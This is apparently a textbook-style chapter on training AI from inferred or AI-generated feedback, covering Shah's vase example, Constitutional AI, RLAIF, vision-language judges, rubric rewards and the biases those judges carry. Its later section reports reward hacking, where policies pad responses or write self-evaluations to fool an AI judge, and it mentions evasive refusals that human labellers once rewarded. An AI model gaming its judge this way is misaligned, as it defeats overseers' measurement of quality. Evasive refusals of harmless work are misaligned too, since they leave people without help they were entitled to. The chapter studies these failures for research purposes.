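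In the main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest route, and she forgets to say that the robot shouldn't break it. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

For each candidate reward function, the calculation adds up the probabilities that someone with those preferences would have acted out each past that could have led to the room's current state. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she is indifferent to the vase and would walk through it half the time, the chance that it survives is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If she cares about it and avoids it 99 times in 100, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. The intact vase therefore favours the explanation that Alice cares about it by about 900 to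 1. The carpet is no evidence either way, because it would look the same whether or not Alice likes walking on it.

The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the one Alice specified. Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and compared it with simpler precautions, such as a penalty for changing anything. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot with that penalty immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in place. The robot that reasoned about the past left the train alone, since the train's movements didn't help explain anything Alice had done. In another grid world, the robot had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket near some apple trees and started picking apples.

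This method drops every condition of a queryable teacher, because it has no teacher. Assumptions about past human action take the teacher's place, and each of them can fail:

- *Alice had the opportunity to do otherwise.* When the vase stood far from any route she would take, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. It avoided the vase when it didn't know where she had started, because some of the pasts it then considered led past the vase.
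- *The robot knows roughly how long she has been there.* If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes 100 steps when she had only a few, it concludes that someone who picked just two apples can't care much about apples.
- *Her actions caused what the robot sees.* People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it.

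The researchers also gave the robot a complete description of how its world works and a list of features that might matter, which is unrealistic outside a grid world. A grid world is also small enough to go through every possible past.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots, which have too many possible pasts to list. Its program samples likely pasts by working backwards from the present situation. One network predicts which action led to that situation, and another predicts the situation before that action. The program then runs its current policy forwards from the start of the sampled past. It raises the reward for features that are common in the sampled past and lowers it for those common in the forward run. When the two match, the learned reward accounts for the observed situation.

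In *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021), a program learned from a single snapshot of Half-Cheetah balancing on its front leg to balance in roughly the same way, although the robot's head sometimes touched the ground. Lindner and Shah contrast this with the about 750 comparisons a person would need to make to teach the same robot to run. But a snapshot contains the speed of every joint as well as its position, which makes the task easier. The snapshots also came from policies that already had the skill, so somebody or something had to produce the behaviour first. The program also used a simulator to run its policies forwards.

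Lindner and colleagues don't expect this to fully replace other feedback. If Bob's room is a mess because he has been too busy to clean it, the mess doesn't show how tidy he would like it to be. The approach also has a built-in conflict, because the inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while any instruction requires some change. Shah and colleagues balanced the two with a weight tuned for their experiments. They suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about such a conflict and ask her what she wants.

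## Letting an AI model answer instead

A robot that asks Alice what she wants has to wait until she is free. An AI model can answer in her place at any hour, as long as someone has described what she wants in words. Researchers call such answers *AI feedback*. A synthetic teacher also works without a person, but it needs a known reward function, not just a description.

An AI judge easily meets the five conditions for a queryable teacher, so the open question is how good its answers are.

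### Sixteen written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic chat assistant to avoid harmful responses without human labels about harm. They started with an assistant trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. They wrote 16 principles and used them in two stages.

The first stage changes how the assistant writes before reinforcement learning begins:

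1. The helpful assistant answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The program draws one of the principles at random and tells the assistant to criticise its own response accordingly.
3. The assistant rewrites the response. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions.
4. A language model without this earlier training learns to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful responses.

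People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The assistant's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

In the second stage, the new model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A *feedback model* receives the conversation, one of the principles and the two responses, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The program takes the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token and scales them to add up to 1, so 0.60 and 0.15 become 0.8 and 0.2. These labels replace the weights μ₁ and μ₂, which are 1 and 0 when a person picks the first response.

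The reward model then trains on the 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the policy trains on the reward model as usual. Rounding the AI's probability labels to 1 and 0 gave much worse results. The feedback model judged better when it reasoned step by step first, but it was then nearly always almost certain of its answer. The researchers limited those probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent because without the limit the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

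Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, but the two had been trained to different standards. The workers who produced the human labels in the earlier project had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. Part of the gap therefore comes from the change of instructions.

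The episode also shows an advantage of AI feedback. Developers who change their minds about evasive replies can edit a principle and generate new labels instead of collecting human labels again.

With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases, telling people who had asked harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Drawing a principle at random for each label, instead of reusing one, made the reward model more robust.

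### Human and AI labels for the same task

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels directly. They took pairs of Reddit summaries and chat responses that people had already compared, and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs. They fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, then used each to train a policy, starting from the smallest version of PaLM 2. People judged the results.

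| Measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In head-to-head comparisons of summaries and helpful replies, people preferred the two policies about equally. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length lowers the rates at which people preferred their summaries to the starting model's from 71 and 73 percent to 59 and 61 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came with extra length, whether people or an AI model gave the labels.

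The AI's choice matched the human one in 78 percent of summary pairs, while people agree with one another in 73 to 77 percent. This comparison makes the AI look a little better than it was, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been very confident. Smaller versions of PaLM 2 matched the human choice less often, in 74 and 63 percent of pairs.

The researchers also showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times, and so changed its choice of summary, for 18 percent of pairs. The smallest did so for 56 percent. An AI judge can therefore be inconsistent even when its instructions are fixed. Averaging the answers from both orders corrects for this position bias but takes twice as many queries.

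At 2023 prices, a label from GPT-4 cost about $0.06, including showing it the pair in both orders, and a human label cost about $0.67. Labelling 60,000 comparisons would therefore cost about $3,600 with GPT-4 and $40,000 with people. These estimates leave out the cost of training labellers and setting up the AI.

This experiment changed who answered, not when, since both reward models stayed frozen while the policies trained. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had no reward model at all. Their smallest model scored each response from 1 to 10 as the policy wrote it. The program read off the probability P(i) of each score i and calculated

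score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

People preferred this policy's summaries 60 percent of the time over those from a policy trained on a reward model fitted to the same judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that fitting a reward model loses some of the judge's information, and that the reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

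For helpful replies, the same model was both the judge and the starting policy. People preferred the trained policy's replies to the starting policy's 66 percent of the time, so a model's judgements can improve its own replies.

### Comparing pictures of a robot

A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text, so it can judge behaviour that is hard to describe in words, such as how well a robot has folded a cloth. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used one as the teacher in PEBBLE. A person writes only a short description of the goal, such as minimising the distance between a cube and a hole. At intervals, the program picks random pairs of images from the robot's experience and sends them to the model, which writes a comparison of how well each image achieves the goal. The program then gives this comparison back to the model, which chooses a label: first image, second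 image or no discernible difference. The program discards pairs with the last label.

On six of seven simulated tasks, the robot learned at least as well as it did from a synthetic teacher that used the official reward. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the official reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary. The exception was folding cloth, which Gemini Pro, the model used for the other tasks, judged so poorly that Wang and colleagues switched to GPT-4V.

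Asking the model to score single images from 0 to 1 worked worse on every task than asking it to compare images. When the robot had to open a drawer, the learned reward stayed at zero, probably because most of the model's scores were zero. People also find it easier to compare consistently than to score.

The vision-language model was right more often when one image showed much more progress than the other. The researchers also made the images easier to judge by making the robot arm transparent in three tasks, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real camera. Their method compares single images, so the goal has to be visible in one. For example, a still image of Hopper upside down doesn't show whether it will land on its foot.

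Position bias affects these judges too. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small vision-language models on 10,000 comparisons per task, showing each pair in both orders. On four robot-arm tasks, at least 80 percent of the labels favoured the second image. The second image is better in only half of the comparisons, so a judge this biased can be right at most about 70 percent of the time. Labels for most tasks were still more accurate than guessing, and they could speed up learning.

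Querying a vision-language model thousands of times is also slow and expensive, and the model often gives no preference. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) queries it only about pairs that are both informative and easy to tell apart. The robot starts with a reward built from the model's guidance and later switches to one learned from comparisons. The method succeeded in 88.9 percent of attempts on average, 23.3 percentage points more than the baselines. A real Mobile ALOHA robot also learned three tasks with this method, training entirely on the hardware.

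The reward model is optional here as well. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the vision-language model's preferences.

### Labels from fixed rules

A program can also label comparisons by following rules that a person has written. *SPLC* does this for a robot that moves through crowds. Given two recorded clips, it applies the rules in order:

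1. If only one clip contains a collision, the other clip gets a weight of 0.9 and the one with the collision gets 0.1.
2. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets closer to its destination gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3.
3. The program adjusts the weights from the second rule slightly, in favour of the clip in which the robot spent less time too close to pedestrians.

The program labelled 2,000 pairs from an archive, fitted a reward model and trained policies on it with three offline algorithms. The table shows how often each policy reached its destination in 500 simulated tests.

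| Offline algorithm | Hand-written reward | Reward from human labels | Reward from rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

The researchers attribute the weaker results from human labels to people's subjectivity. The test also favours the rules, because it counts collisions and arrivals, which the rules prioritise. Someone who dislikes a robot cutting between two friends may give labels that lower the arrival rate.

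A rule-based program uses only the criteria its writer thought of, in the priority the writer gave them. The adjustment for crowding pedestrians is at most 0.08, so the clip that makes more progress never falls below 0.62. The program will therefore prefer a robot that gets a centimetre further, even if it crowds people all the way. But ordering a few criteria is easier than choosing exact weights for a reward formula, and the reward model can learn patterns from the clips that the rules don't mention.

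### Dividing the work

Language model developers combine several kinds of teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text into three parts. The model first learns the question-and-answer format by imitating examples. Preference training then shapes its style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Finally, reinforcement learning with automatic checks improves it on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems.

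The textbook traces this mixture from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained on human comparisons, through Tülu 3, which added automatic checks, to DeepSeek R1, which used them on a much larger scale. Automatic checks can be run indefinitely, but they miss anything nobody wrote a check for, as METR found with AI-written code.

When a reward function is learned from preferences, people commonly give their answers in advance and AI models answer new queries during training. As *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes it, people label large batches of responses, and developers fit reward models called AutoRaters to the labels. The AutoRaters then answer during training because querying people at that stage is expensive.

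Some tasks, such as answering a medical question, fall between automatic checks and open-ended preferences because a good response has features that can be listed but no single correct wording. For these, developers use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. An AI judge checks a response against the criteria, and the resulting score is the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls this a standard way to train language models on tasks without verifiable answers.

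Anthropic still uses written principles, but they have grown from 16 short instructions into a long document, published in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, its model Claude uses this document to generate training data, including example conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses, which Anthropic can then use to train later versions. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that the document plays "a crucial role" in training and is the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be.

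Anthropic generally prefers explaining values to imposing rules, because a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than its writer intended. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Some fixed rules remain for cases where an error would be very harmful, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

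### How a policy exploits its judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores cancels out over many responses, but bias doesn't. Suppose a judge gives one extra point for every hundred words. A policy can then gain two points by adding two hundred words of padding, and asking the same judge again won't reveal the mistake. Reward hacking occurs when training raises scores through a bias like this instead of by improving the responses.

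Human labellers can share biases too, as when those in Ziegler and colleagues' study rewarded summaries copied from the source text. But individual quirks partly cancel out across many labellers, while a single AI judge applies the same quirks to every response.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a model was trained on rubrics. A judge using the rubrics preferred the trained model's response to the original model's for 85.8 percent of prompts, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's response for 78.4 percent.

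Criteria that reward a response for including particular content accounted for 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight. For example, a response to a question about pregnancy could earn credit for stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, and the share of such criteria it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. It did worse on criteria about what a response should leave out. Standard advice to see a doctor could also meet some of the safety criteria, whether or not the response dealt with the danger. This is close to the habit that Askell and colleagues worry a narrow rule could teach.

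Some policies exploit the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own responses to fool the judge. It also cites findings that a fixed rubric goes out of date as the policy changes, and that gains measured by a model's own grading may disappear when a stronger judge does the grading.

In all these cases, the judge evaluates the policy's latest responses, so the feedback is up to date. That was enough in the Atari experiments, where the synthetic teacher never overrated the exploits. When the judge does overrate an exploit, its new feedback reinforces that exploit.

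Changing the rubric can make it harder to exploit. Rubric Dropout removes randomly selected criteria from the reward at each training step, dropping the same ones for all responses to a prompt so that their scores stay comparable. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. The researchers checked the results with a stronger judge that the policy had not trained on, because exploitation could not be detected from the training judge's scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts.

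### What people still do

With AI feedback, people work at other stages of training, writing the goal for a robot, the order of rules for a crowd, or the principles for a chatbot. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles in an ad hoc way for research and thought a wider group of people should refine them. A few sentences are enough to guide the AI judge because it has already learned from human writing roughly what words like "ethical" and "polite" mean. A mistake in one of those sentences can therefore affect thousands of labels.

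AI models now also help write constitutions and rubrics. Claude's constitution lists several Claude models among its authors, and some developers generate rubrics automatically from reference answers.

People also check the results. Bai and colleagues used no human labels of harm for training, but they collected more than 18,000 judgements from crowdworkers to compare their assistants. Lee and colleagues had three people rate each of about 2,000 sets of responses. They chose the final version of each policy partly by AI judgement and partly by reading a dozen examples.

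Developers can also use a checked sample to correct the judge's labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical review, describes work on combining many biased AI labels with a few reliable human ones. In a simple version, an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and picks the longer response in 70 percent of them. People then label a random 1,000 of these pairs and pick the longer response in 58 percent. The 12-point gap estimates the judge's bias towards length, give or take about three points, and a developer can correct for it across all 100,000 labels. People have to notice that length matters before anyone can measure this bias.

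Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. When they combined human and AI labels for summaries, the results were no better than with human labels alone, but they suggest training on AI feedback first and then asking people for feedback on the improved policy.

Bai and colleagues warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model that people have not thoroughly tested or observed. Askell and colleagues expect that training will sometimes leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views, so they ask Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to find and correct such faults.
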